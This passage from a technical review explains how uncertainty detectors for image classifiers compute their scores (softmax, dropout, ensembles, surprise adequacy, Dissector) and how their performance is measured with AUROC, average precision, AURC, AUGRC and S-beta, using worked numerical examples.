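Other researchers generate candidate images with networks and have people label them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, produced digits on networks' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 participants. The resulting dataset, variMNIST, has 19,943 images. Because people labelled the images, there is no need to assume that a boundary image must be ambiguous. The selection still favours images on which networks are uncertain, so part of the circularity objection also applies here.

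CIFAR-10H uses the 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs rather than generated images, with at least 50 human judgements for each, according to *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024). With fewer judgements, a second label is more likely to be missed. If one person in five would choose it, a group of six will miss it about 26% of the time, but a group of 50 almost never will. FER+, a set of faces labelled by expression, also records disagreement between annotators, according to *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026).

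Disagreement is an imperfect measure of true ambiguity. The 2024 paper shows a CIFAR-10H photograph of a cat in a person's arms that divided the annotators although it does not look ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that many of the genuinely ambiguous photographs in CIFAR-10H are unclear because they are only 32 pixels wide. Higher resolution would remove much of this ambiguity. The 2026 paper also studies photographs of skin lesions, where experts can disagree about the diagnosis itself. The public dataset does not include the individual doctors' opinions, so the paper simulates them from published patterns of disagreement.

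## How do detectors turn a network's behaviour into an uncertainty score?

A detector can calculate its uncertainty score from a single softmax output, from the spread of repeated predictions, or from the distance between the input and the training data. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors that cover all three approaches. In the formulas below, a higher score means more uncertainty.

### Scores from one softmax output

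Four common scores use only the softmax values p₁, p₂, … that the classifier already produces:

- highest value: 1 − max pᵢ
- gap between the top two: 1 − (largest pᵢ − second-largest pᵢ)
- entropy: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
- DeepGini: 1 − Σ pᵢ²

*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) explains its score using a bag of objects whose classes are mixed in the same proportions as the softmax values. The score is the probability that two objects drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different classes. It is 0.5 for softmax values of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.18 for (0.9, 0.1). Feng and colleagues describe entropy as almost equivalent, but prefer DeepGini because it needs no logarithms.

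With only two classes, all four scores rank inputs in the same order and so have the same AUROC, but with three or more classes their rankings can differ.

| Softmax values | Highest value | Top-two gap | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

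The output (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) when measured by the highest value or the gap between the top two values, because these measures depend on how clearly one class leads. It is less uncertain when measured by entropy or DeepGini, which also depend on how many other classes remain possible.

These scores take almost no computation and work with any trained classifier, but not with a network that outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle. They also reflect the network's overconfidence and, according to a common criticism that Weiss and Tonella report, have little theoretical basis.

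### Scores from repeated predictions

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles collect several predictions for the same input to check whether an equally good network would have given a different answer, which a single output cannot show.

Monte Carlo dropout uses the dropout layers that many networks already have. During training, these layers set each neuron's output to zero with a fixed probability, which helps stop the network from memorising its training data. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Yarin Gal and colleagues proposed leaving it on, so that each run uses a slightly different part of the network and gives a slightly different prediction. They showed that the result approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for every weight instead of a single value. Calculating those distributions exactly is impractical for large networks.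 Weiss and Tonella also tried an approximation called Flipout, which builds distributions into the layers, but training on traffic signs sometimes failed to converge.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately for the same task from different random starting weights. Each network classifies every input.

Suppose that either method produces T predictions. Let pₜ(c) be the softmax value for class c in prediction t, let p̄(c) be its average over all T predictions, and let H be the entropy. The overall prediction is the class with the highest average. Four scores are in common use:

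- mean softmax: 1 − max p̄(c)
- variation ratio: the share of the T predictions whose top class differs from the overall prediction
- predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

Weiss and Tonella found that about 20 predictions worked nearly as well as much larger numbers. The variation ratio is an exception because with 20 predictions it can only change in steps of 0.05, so there may be no threshold that gives the false-alarm rate a developer wants. The dropout rate mattered less than one might expect, and rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well.

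### An ensemble of two networks

The two images used earlier to explain AmbiguousMNIST's filter show how mutual information distinguishes ambiguity from disagreement between models. When both networks output (0.5, 0.5), their average and each individual output have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.

When one network outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but each network's own entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. The table adds two less extreme cases.

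| Outputs of the two networks | Mean softmax | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Average of the two entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0, if both break the tie the same way | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

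Mean softmax, like predictive entropy, gives the two original images the same score. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, in which predictive entropy is the total uncertainty, the average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

A detector meant to reject ambiguous images should not rely on mutual information alone, which can be zero for a perfectly ambiguous image. If both networks output (1, 0) for an image of the other class, all four scores are 0.

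### Surprise adequacy

Networks can make the same prediction for an image that is nothing like their training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring this difference from the training data directly. They originally wanted to judge test sets, which they argue should include inputs that are surprising but not so strange as to be irrelevant.

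Their method records the outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, called the input's activation trace, a(x). The detector compares this trace with those of the training images, usually only the ones that the network assigned to the same class. The three versions differ in how they compare the traces.

**Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA)** estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

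LSA(x) = −log[ (1/n) Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) ]

K is a bell-shaped curve. One is centred on each of the n training traces, so the sum is large where many curves overlap. A density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. The user must choose the width of the curves. To save time, Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose output hardly varies.

**Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA)** uses individual training images:

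DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(t₁)‖ / ‖a(t₁) − a(t₂)‖

Here t₁ is the training image whose trace is closest to x's among those assigned to the same class as x, and t₂ is the training image whose trace is closest to t₁'s among those assigned to any other class.

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons. The training traces are (0, 0) and (1, 0) for the digit 3, and (4, 0) and (5, 0) for the digit 5. The network classifies four new images as 3s.

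| New trace | Closest "3" and distance | Distance from there to the closest "5" | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0), 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| (2.4, 0) | (1, 0), 1.4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| (1, 6) | (1, 0), 6 | 3 | 2.00 |

The top two images are equally far from a known 3, but (1, 1) gets a higher score because its neighbour is closer to the 5s. The image at (2.4, 0) is almost halfway between the classes but scores much lower than the one at (1, 6), which is far from both. DSA therefore rises towards a class boundary, as Kim and colleagues intended, but rises much more for unfamiliar inputs.

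DSA is slow because it measures the distance from each new trace to every stored one. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the program and cut the time for 10,000 MNIST images from 132 seconds to 4 on a desktop computer. Using a random third of the training images lowered the AUROC on adversarial digits by less than 1%.

**Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA)**, which *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) introduced for a self-driving application, replaces the individual images with a summary of them:

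MDSA(x) = √( (a(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a(x) − μ) )

μ is the average training trace, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron's output varies and which neurons vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a change count for more if it is unusual. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 2, another has one of 0.5, and they vary independently, a change of 2 gives a distance of 1 for the first neuron and 4 for the other.

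*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) prints the formula with C instead of its inverse, although its estimate of the running time includes inverting the matrix. Once the program has calculated μ and C⁻¹, it no longer needs the training images, so MDSA remains fast on large datasets. However, summarising the training traces this way loses detail. If people write 7s in two distinct styles, the average trace may lie between the two groups, where there are no training traces. MDSA would give an input with that average trace a score of zero, while LSA and DSA could give it a high score.

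How well all three versions work depends on which layer they use. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella cite a network for which the wrong choice lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82. In Kim and colleagues' 2023 tests on adversarial inputs, the last hidden layer was best in only 17 of 57 cases, although many researchers assume it is the best choice. In one of the other cases, LSA had an AUROC of 0.38, so it tended to rate the attacked digits as more ordinary than the clean ones. A developer who tries several layers on one kind of difficult input may therefore pick a layer that works poorly on another kind.

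The random numbers used in training also affect how well a detector performs. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella trained 100 networks of the same design, and the AUROC of LSA on adversarial digits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

These methods normally need the original training data, which the user of a downloaded network may not have. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) used a diffusion model in place of that data. The rank correlation between its scores and those computed from the training data was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ImageNet.

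### Reconstruction error and Dissector

An autoencoder measures unfamiliarity without using the classifier at all. Its score is the reconstruction error, such as the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂:

E(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

SelfOracle, described earlier as a validator, is a detector of this kind. Developers can replace the classifier without retraining the autoencoder, as long as the training data stay the same. But an input gets the same score whether the classifier is good or bad, so the score cannot reflect a particular classifier's mistakes.

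Dissector checks how a network reached its prediction. In *DISSECTOR*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) expected a network's confidence to grow from layer to layer on inputs it can handle, and its intermediate predictions to be confused on others. Their method trains a small classifier on each layer's activations and measures how strongly each classifier's output supports the network's final prediction. A weighted average of these support values gives the prediction's validity, and low validity means high uncertainty.

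For example, suppose that three layers have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Support values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 give a validity of (0.4 + 1.4 + 2.85) / 6 = 0.78. If the support values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95, the validity falls to 0.61, although the last layer's support is the same. A score based only on the final softmax output could fail to reflect this difference.

### Which of these are uncertainty estimates?

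Strictly speaking, only the scores from softmax outputs and repeated predictions estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The others measure whether an input is unfamiliar or the network processes it unusually. Weiss and colleagues included them in their comparison because a system can apply a threshold to any of the scores.

| Detector | Preparation | Work for each input | Strictly an uncertainty estimate? |
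|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores, including DeepGini | None | One ordinary prediction | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network has dropout layers | About 20 predictions | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | Training about 20 networks | About 20 predictions | Yes |
| LSA | Storing training traces and fitting the density | Evaluating the density, which is slow for large datasets | No |
| DSA | Storing training traces | Measuring the distance to every stored trace | No |
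| MDSA | Calculating an average and a covariance matrix | One matrix calculation | No |
| Autoencoder | Training another network | One reconstruction | No |
| Dissector | Training a small classifier for each layer | 3.3 to 5.8 extra milliseconds in Wang and colleagues' tests | No |

In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) showed that detectors using different scores can miss different inputs. They trained a classifier on two crescent-shaped groups of points and tested four detectors on three clusters that belonged to neither group. The Mahalanobis distance from all the training data caught only the cluster farthest away. A reconstruction error calculated separately for each class caught that cluster and one other. The largest softmax value caught only points near the decision boundary. A detector based on whether a point's nearest neighbours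 belonged to different classes caught only the cluster with neighbours from both classes.

Kaur and colleagues then combined the detectors, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary points. The Mahalanobis distance and the softmax score together caught 63% of the outliers, and all four detectors together caught more than 99%. Their method learns a weight for each score from examples of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, so it may work less well on kinds of outlier missing from those examples. They report that adversarial inputs made from ordinary images can substitute for real outliers.

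### Feature collapse

A network can also process an unfamiliar image as if it were a familiar one. This happens in feature collapse, when very different inputs produce nearly the same activations inside the network. Training preserves the information that separates the network's classes but does little to preserve other information.

For example, the two-feature classifier used earlier to explain adversarial attacks computes z = 2x₁ − x₂, so the ordinary input (1, 0) and the distant input (10, 18) both have z = 2. The classifier assigns both to class A with a confidence of 0.88. Every softmax score is the same for the two inputs, even though they are about 20 units apart, because computing z discards that information.

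Weiss and colleagues suggest that feature collapse explains why softmax scores, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and Dissector were weaker on some corrupted and invalid images, especially for classifiers trained on the more varied images of Fashion-MNIST. They did not measure the collapse, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Repeated predictions only partly solve this problem. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same activations before the first dropout layer, dropout gives the same range of predictions for both. The members of an ensemble learn different features, but their mutual information stays low if they all assign the unfamiliar image to the same class.

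Feature collapse can also affect surprise adequacy. If the chosen layer comes after the collapse, an unfamiliar input's trace lies among the training traces and gets a low score. An earlier layer may still show the difference. An autoencoder that works directly on the pixels avoids the classifier's feature collapse, but it may still reconstruct unfamiliar images well and so give them low scores.

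### Do softmax and dropout capture epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether the scores that need less computation reflect a model's lack of knowledge at all. Weiss and colleagues cite work suggesting that softmax entropy and Monte Carlo dropout detect only aleatoric uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella mention Ian Osband's similar argument that dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty.

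In the two-network example, a softmax output of (0.5, 0.5) from one network could mean that the image is ambiguous, or that the network has not learned enough to classify it. A single output is not enough to tell which. Dropout produces several outputs, but how much they vary depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

However, Weiss and colleagues found that detectors based on softmax, including dropout and ensembles, did better than chance on corrupted, adversarial and invalid images as well as ambiguous ones. *Position*, the 2025 paper on language-model agents, offers an explanation: networks often produce flatter softmax values for unfamiliar inputs, so a score intended to measure aleatoric uncertainty also rises for these inputs.

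Both sides can therefore be right, because a softmax score can be useful for finding unfamiliar inputs without measuring epistemic uncertainty. The score stops being useful when the softmax values do not flatten, as with feature collapse or a strong adversarial attack.

### Can a detector separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Distinguishing the causes of uncertainty is necessary only when a system responds differently to each one, rather than just accepting or rejecting predictions. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, points out that measuring something extra about the input can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. For a doubtful scan, that could mean taking another scan of the same patient instead of adding similar scans to the training set.

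The entropy formulas, which appear to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, have given discouraging results on real networks. *Position* describes a 2024 experiment that applied them to an ensemble trained on ImageNet, where the two scores were almost perfectly correlated. In related tests, the scores were about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and about equally good at predicting disagreement between human annotators. On such a network, a developer who had one score would learn almost nothing more from the other.

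In a different 2025 paper, also titled *Position*, Sebastián Jiménez, Mira Jürgens and Willem Waegeman show that bias, an error the models share, makes aleatoric uncertainty look too large and epistemic uncertainty too small. For example, both networks in an ensemble might be too simple to recognise a clear image of a 1, so both output (0.5, 0.5). The formulas would then give an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.69 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, even though the uncertainty comes from the models.

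They also argue that each method captures only some of the ways a model could have turned out differently. For instance, an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights does not show how the predictions would change with another sample of training images.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that derives both scores from an input's nearest training examples instead of from the same set of softmax outputs. Epistemic uncertainty is high where there are few examples nearby, and aleatoric uncertainty is high where there are many but their labels conflict. This fits the definitions better. However, if the method measures distance inside the network, feature collapse can still make an unfamiliar input appear to have many neighbours.

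The best recent evidence that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated comes from specially designed networks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies networks that first predict human-understandable concepts and then use them to choose a class. It calculates epistemic uncertainty from the variance of an ensemble and trains a separate output to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, or ambiguity. The epistemic score was associated with wrong predictions, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. On data with records of human disagreement, the aleatoric score tracked that disagreement.

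This is consistent with the ImageNet result because the two scores came from different parts of the model rather than from a single entropy formula. But the aleatoric score tracked human disagreement only where the dataset recorded that disagreement, and ordinary image datasets usually have only one label per image.

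## How is a detector's performance measured on generated inputs?

Before calculating a score, a tester has to decide whether the detector should separate generated inputs from nominal ones or wrong predictions from right ones. These two tasks conflict when the network classifies a generated, blurred 7 correctly or gets an ordinary digit wrong.

| Input | Reject, if the task is to find generated inputs? | Reject, if the task is to find wrong predictions? |
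|---|---|---|
| Nominal, classified correctly | No | No |
| Nominal, misclassified | No | Yes |
| Generated, classified correctly | Yes | No |
| Generated, misclassified | Yes | Yes |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues call these two targets the outlier label and the failure label in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They argue that a detector meant to catch a classifier's mistakes should be tested on the failure label. How much blur makes an image an outlier is a matter of opinion, and a detector scores better on the outlier label when it accepts nominal images that the classifier gets wrong. They make an exception for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier.

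For invalid inputs the two tasks coincide. Ambiguous inputs fit the first task better, because the network can match the recorded label by luck.

The first task can also be an unfair test of an uncertainty score, because unfamiliar inputs are not always uncertain. Li and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2025 paper and make a similar objection to scores based on distance from the training data.

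### Four measures on the same ten predictions

Suppose a network makes ten predictions, three of them wrong. Ranked from most to least uncertain, they are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right. The wrong predictions are the positive class, the cases that the detector should reject.

**AUROC** is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right prediction in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty. Here that is 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21 = 0.76. It is also the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate (the share of wrong predictions rejected) against the false-alarm rate (the share of right predictions rejected) at every threshold.

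**Average precision** is calculated by going down the list, finding the share of predictions so far that are wrong at each wrong prediction, and averaging those shares. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, which average 0.70.

**The false-positive rate at 95% detection** is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. With only three errors, the detector must catch all of them, which means rejecting the first seven predictions. These include four of the seven correct predictions, so the rate is 4/7, or 57%.

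**The risk-coverage curve** starts from the other end of the list and accepts the least uncertain predictions first. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverage levels, which *ShiftGuard* (2026), a recent evaluation of image-classification detectors, calculates as

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

Rₖ is the error rate among the k least uncertain of N predictions. In the example, the first three accepted predictions are right, so R₁ to R₃ are 0. The fourth is wrong, so R₄ is 1/4, and R₁₀ is 3/10. The AURC is 0.15, where lower values are better.

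Now suppose that there are ten times as many right predictions, in the same positions relative to the wrong ones.

| Measure | Ten predictions | Ten times as many right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average precision | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | 57% | 57% |
| AURC | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The detector ranks predictions exactly as well as before, but its average precision has fallen. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains, guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the class balance, but its precision-based score changes with the share of positives. In the example, this score for guessing falls from about 0.30 to 0.04.

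### When each measure misleads

AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and the detector catches 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It rejects 80 wrong predictions and 495 correct ones, so only 14% of its alarms are for wrong predictions. Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision for this reason. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) also calls precision-recall curves more informative on unbalanced data.

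McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, is not generally better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing models on unbalanced data. It can also favour improvements in groups where positives are common. On MNIST-C, that would mean favouring a detector that does well on shifted digits, which networks often misclassify, over one that does well on noisy digits.

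The tester decides how many difficult images to include in a generated test set, and average precision depends on that proportion. Average precision on a test set that is half corrupted is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision on a camera that produces one bad image in a thousand. AUROC is safer for comparing results across test sets, and precision at the expected error rate is more useful to an operator.

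The choice of positive class can also change the result. *OpenMIBOOD* treats out-of-distribution images as positive, while *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) treats in-distribution images as positive. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC, provided that the tester also reverses the scores, but it does change average precision. Jaeger and colleagues point out that if correct predictions are the positive class, average precision is high simply because most predictions are correct. If incorrect predictions are positive, it tends to be highest early in training, when the classifier makes many errors that are easy to detect.

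The false-positive rate at 95% has two incompatible definitions. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of nominal inputs, and reports the share of outliers it accepts. If right predictions count as nominal and wrong ones as outliers, this definition gives 67% instead of 57% in the example above, because a detector that accepts all seven right predictions misses two of the three wrong ones. Both definitions also depend on a single, arbitrary threshold, so the ranking of two detectors may reverse at 90%.

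A risk-coverage curve shows an operator's trade-off, but the AURC averages over coverage levels that nobody would use. A hospital that can refer at most a fifth of its scans to a doctor needs at least 80% coverage, so the error rate at 10% coverage is irrelevant to it. *ShiftGuard* therefore also reports the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Henriksson and colleagues propose reporting the coverage at which accuracy returns to its level on nominal data and the coverage at which the detector rejects every outlier. When they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, some of the most confident predictions were wrong, so lowering coverage could not remove all the risk. They counted every outlier as an error, although the two datasets share some classes.

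### Why the threshold comes from nominal data

A deployed detector needs a specific threshold. Weiss and Tonella argue that developers cannot choose it by maximising a score over good and bad inputs, because they don't know what bad inputs the system will receive, and any examples they have may be unrepresentative. Weiss and Tonella therefore choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, ε, and set the threshold using a validation set of nominal inputs not used in training. For example, if the network classifies 1,000 validation images correctly and ε is 10%, the threshold is the 100th-highest uncertainty score among those images.

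Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, show that a detector can perform worse when its threshold is tuned on outliers that differ from those in the test. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers, then tested with MNIST digits. Using the largest softmax value as the score gave an F-measure of 24.4 out of 100, compared with 27.2 at the best threshold for the test data. For ReAct, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the figures were 24.9 and 30.3.

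A threshold set on nominal data avoids this dependence on chosen outliers, but its false-alarm rate holds only under nominal conditions. Jaeger and colleagues tested a related method, which sets the threshold so that the error rate among accepted predictions should stay below a chosen limit. With a 15% limit on CIFAR-100, the method worked on ordinary test images but began to fail as the images became more corrupted.

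AUROC does not show how carefully a developer must place the threshold. Suppose one detector gives every nominal input a score of 0.1 and every outlier 0.9, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have a perfect AUROC, but a small error in the threshold could make the second flag every nominal input or miss every outlier. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) proposes the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false-positive and false-negative rates over all thresholds. The first detector has an AUTC of 0.1 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. However, a developer could improve the second detector's AUTC by rescaling its scores to be further apart, without changing how it ranks any two inputs.

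### Supervised accuracy and the S-beta score

A rejected prediction does not affect the system's output, whether it was right or wrong. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, therefore proposed measuring the classifier and detector together. Supervised accuracy, A, is the accuracy on accepted inputs only. The acceptance rate, Δ, is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts:

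A = (accepted and right) / accepted

Δ = accepted / all inputs

A detector can usually raise one by lowering the other, so the S-beta score combines them:

S_β = (1 + β²) · A · Δ / (β² · A + Δ)

With β = 1, accuracy and acceptance count equally. A smaller β gives more weight to accuracy, and a larger one to acceptance. For a network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, the tester first converts the network's performance to a scale from 0 to 1.

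In Weiss and Tonella's extended 2022 study, a digit classifier correctly classified 76% of the corrupted digits in MNIST-C. They used the largest softmax value as the detector and set its threshold to give false alarms on 10% of nominal digits. The detector accepted 49% of the corrupted digits, and the classifier was right on 96% of those. For 1,000 corrupted digits, the approximate counts are as follows.

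| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 470 | 20 | 490 |
| Rejected | 290 | 220 | 510 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The detector caught 220 of 240 errors, or 92%, and cut the error rate from 24% among all predictions to 4% among those it accepted. But it also rejected 290 of 760 correct predictions, so its false-alarm rate was about 38%, not 10%. Corruption raised the uncertainty of many digits that the network could still classify. If the task had been to find corrupted digits, the same decisions would give a detection rate of 51%, because the 470 correct predictions it accepted would also count as misses.

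The S₁ score is 2 × 0.96 × 0.49 / (0.96 + 0.49) = 0.65. With no detector, A is 0.76 and Δ is 1, which gives an S₁ of 0.86. The system therefore scores higher without its detector, even though the detector removed most of the errors. At β = 0.5 the two scores are almost equal, and at β = 0.25 the system scores higher with the detector, at 0.91 against 0.77. This makes S₁ a poor guide to whether a safety-critical system needs a detector. It is more useful for comparing detectors that produce the same number of false alarms on nominal data.

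Even that comparison can be misleading if a score takes only a few values. For an ensemble at the same 10% target, the variation ratio accepted 95% of nominal digits, while the other three scores accepted 88%. On MNIST-C, the variation ratio had a higher S₁ than mean softmax (0.76 against 0.63) but a lower supervised accuracy (91% against 96%). Part of its advantage in S₁ probably came from its looser threshold.

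### The case for one shared measure

Jaeger and colleagues want all researchers who try to catch classifier errors to report AURC. They describe four fields with this aim (misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification) that use different measures and rarely compare their methods with each other's. Research on uncertainty quantification often uses scores that also assess calibration, meaning whether predictions made with, for example, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A detector that uses a threshold needs only scores that rank inputs well, and these calibration measures cannot be applied to detectors that do not output probabilities.

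Their main objection to AUROC is that some detectors change the classifier, and so change which predictions are wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and its detector has an AUROC of 0.80. A second detector requires a different training method, which adds ten errors that are all easy to detect. If the second detector's AUROC is still 0.80 on the old errors and is 1 on the new ones, its overall AUROC is 0.90, which is higher than the first detector's because its classifier makes twice as many mistakes.

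Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this problem in ConfidNet, a detector that learns to predict the softmax value of the correct class. Its inventors had reported a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced the result but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073), so taking both detection and accuracy into account reversed the ranking.

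Every prediction on an image from an entirely new class is a failure. For test sets of such images, they leave out the nominal images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the test measures only how well the detector finds the new classes.

### Objections and later proposals

Traub, Bungert, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, that AURC depends too heavily on the few errors that the network makes with the most confidence. If the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong, the risk curve starts at 100% and stays high for some time. That error adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the confidence ranking.

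Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, not only the accepted ones, before averaging over coverage. The most confident error then counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For right-or-wrong predictions, AUGRC follows from the classifier's accuracy, acc, and the AUROC for detecting its errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

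In the example with the easy errors, the first system scores 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.023. The second scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.036, which is worse, as it should be. Improving either accuracy or ranking while the other stays fixed always improves AUGRC.

AURC can get worse even when accuracy and AUROC both improve. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a system that had higher accuracy and AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. This flaw is especially serious for generated inputs, because a generator may turn a 5 into a 1, and the tester then records an error when the network confidently classifies it as a 1. Across 13 detectors, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. AURC is still common. *ShiftGuard* and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new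 hospital?*, both from November 2026, report it alongside AUROC.

Li, Sha and colleagues object to relying on a single score. Their system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another indicates that the prediction is likely to be right, each with its own threshold. They extend the F-measure and AURC to two scores by taking the best result over all pairs of thresholds. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding a second score to the largest softmax value lowered the AURC at best from 0.368 to 0.313 on far outliers, but only from 0.203 to 0.196 on near ones.

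Some of this improvement is guaranteed, since a system with two thresholds can always switch one off. The test with thresholds chosen in advance on CIFAR-10 is better evidence of a real but small gain. Two scores together reached an F-measure of 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for each alone.

### Designing a fair comparison

The test with MNIST digits also shows why tuning data must be separate from test data. When Li, Sha and colleagues chose both thresholds on the test set itself, the F-measure rose from 26.0 to 31.9, an improvement no developer could obtain in practice. The chest X-ray study avoids this by splitting its test patients at random, using 3,080 to fit combinations of scores and the other 3,081, along with patients from outside hospitals, to evaluate them.

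Details of the calculation can matter as much as the choice of detector. When softmax values are very close to 1, computers round them to exactly 1, which creates ties between predictions with different scores. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of the largest softmax value from 0.86 to 0.95. They also found AURC code that put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise to the results. *ShiftGuard* instead uses the average risk over all possible orders.

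Researchers also need to repeat the training. Weiss and Tonella reran their experiments for the 2022 study, and some rankings changed. On traffic signs, the largest softmax value had a better average rank than an ensemble's variation ratio in 2021 (2.4 against 4.5) but a worse one in 2022 (4.2 against 1.7). The second study included four more detectors, but they ranked near the bottom, so they probably don't explain the reversal. Jaeger and colleagues averaged most of their results over five training runs, and used ten for a set of tissue images on which results varied widely. Traub and colleagues also drew 500 random resamples of each test set, which shows how much a ranking depends on which images are in the test set.

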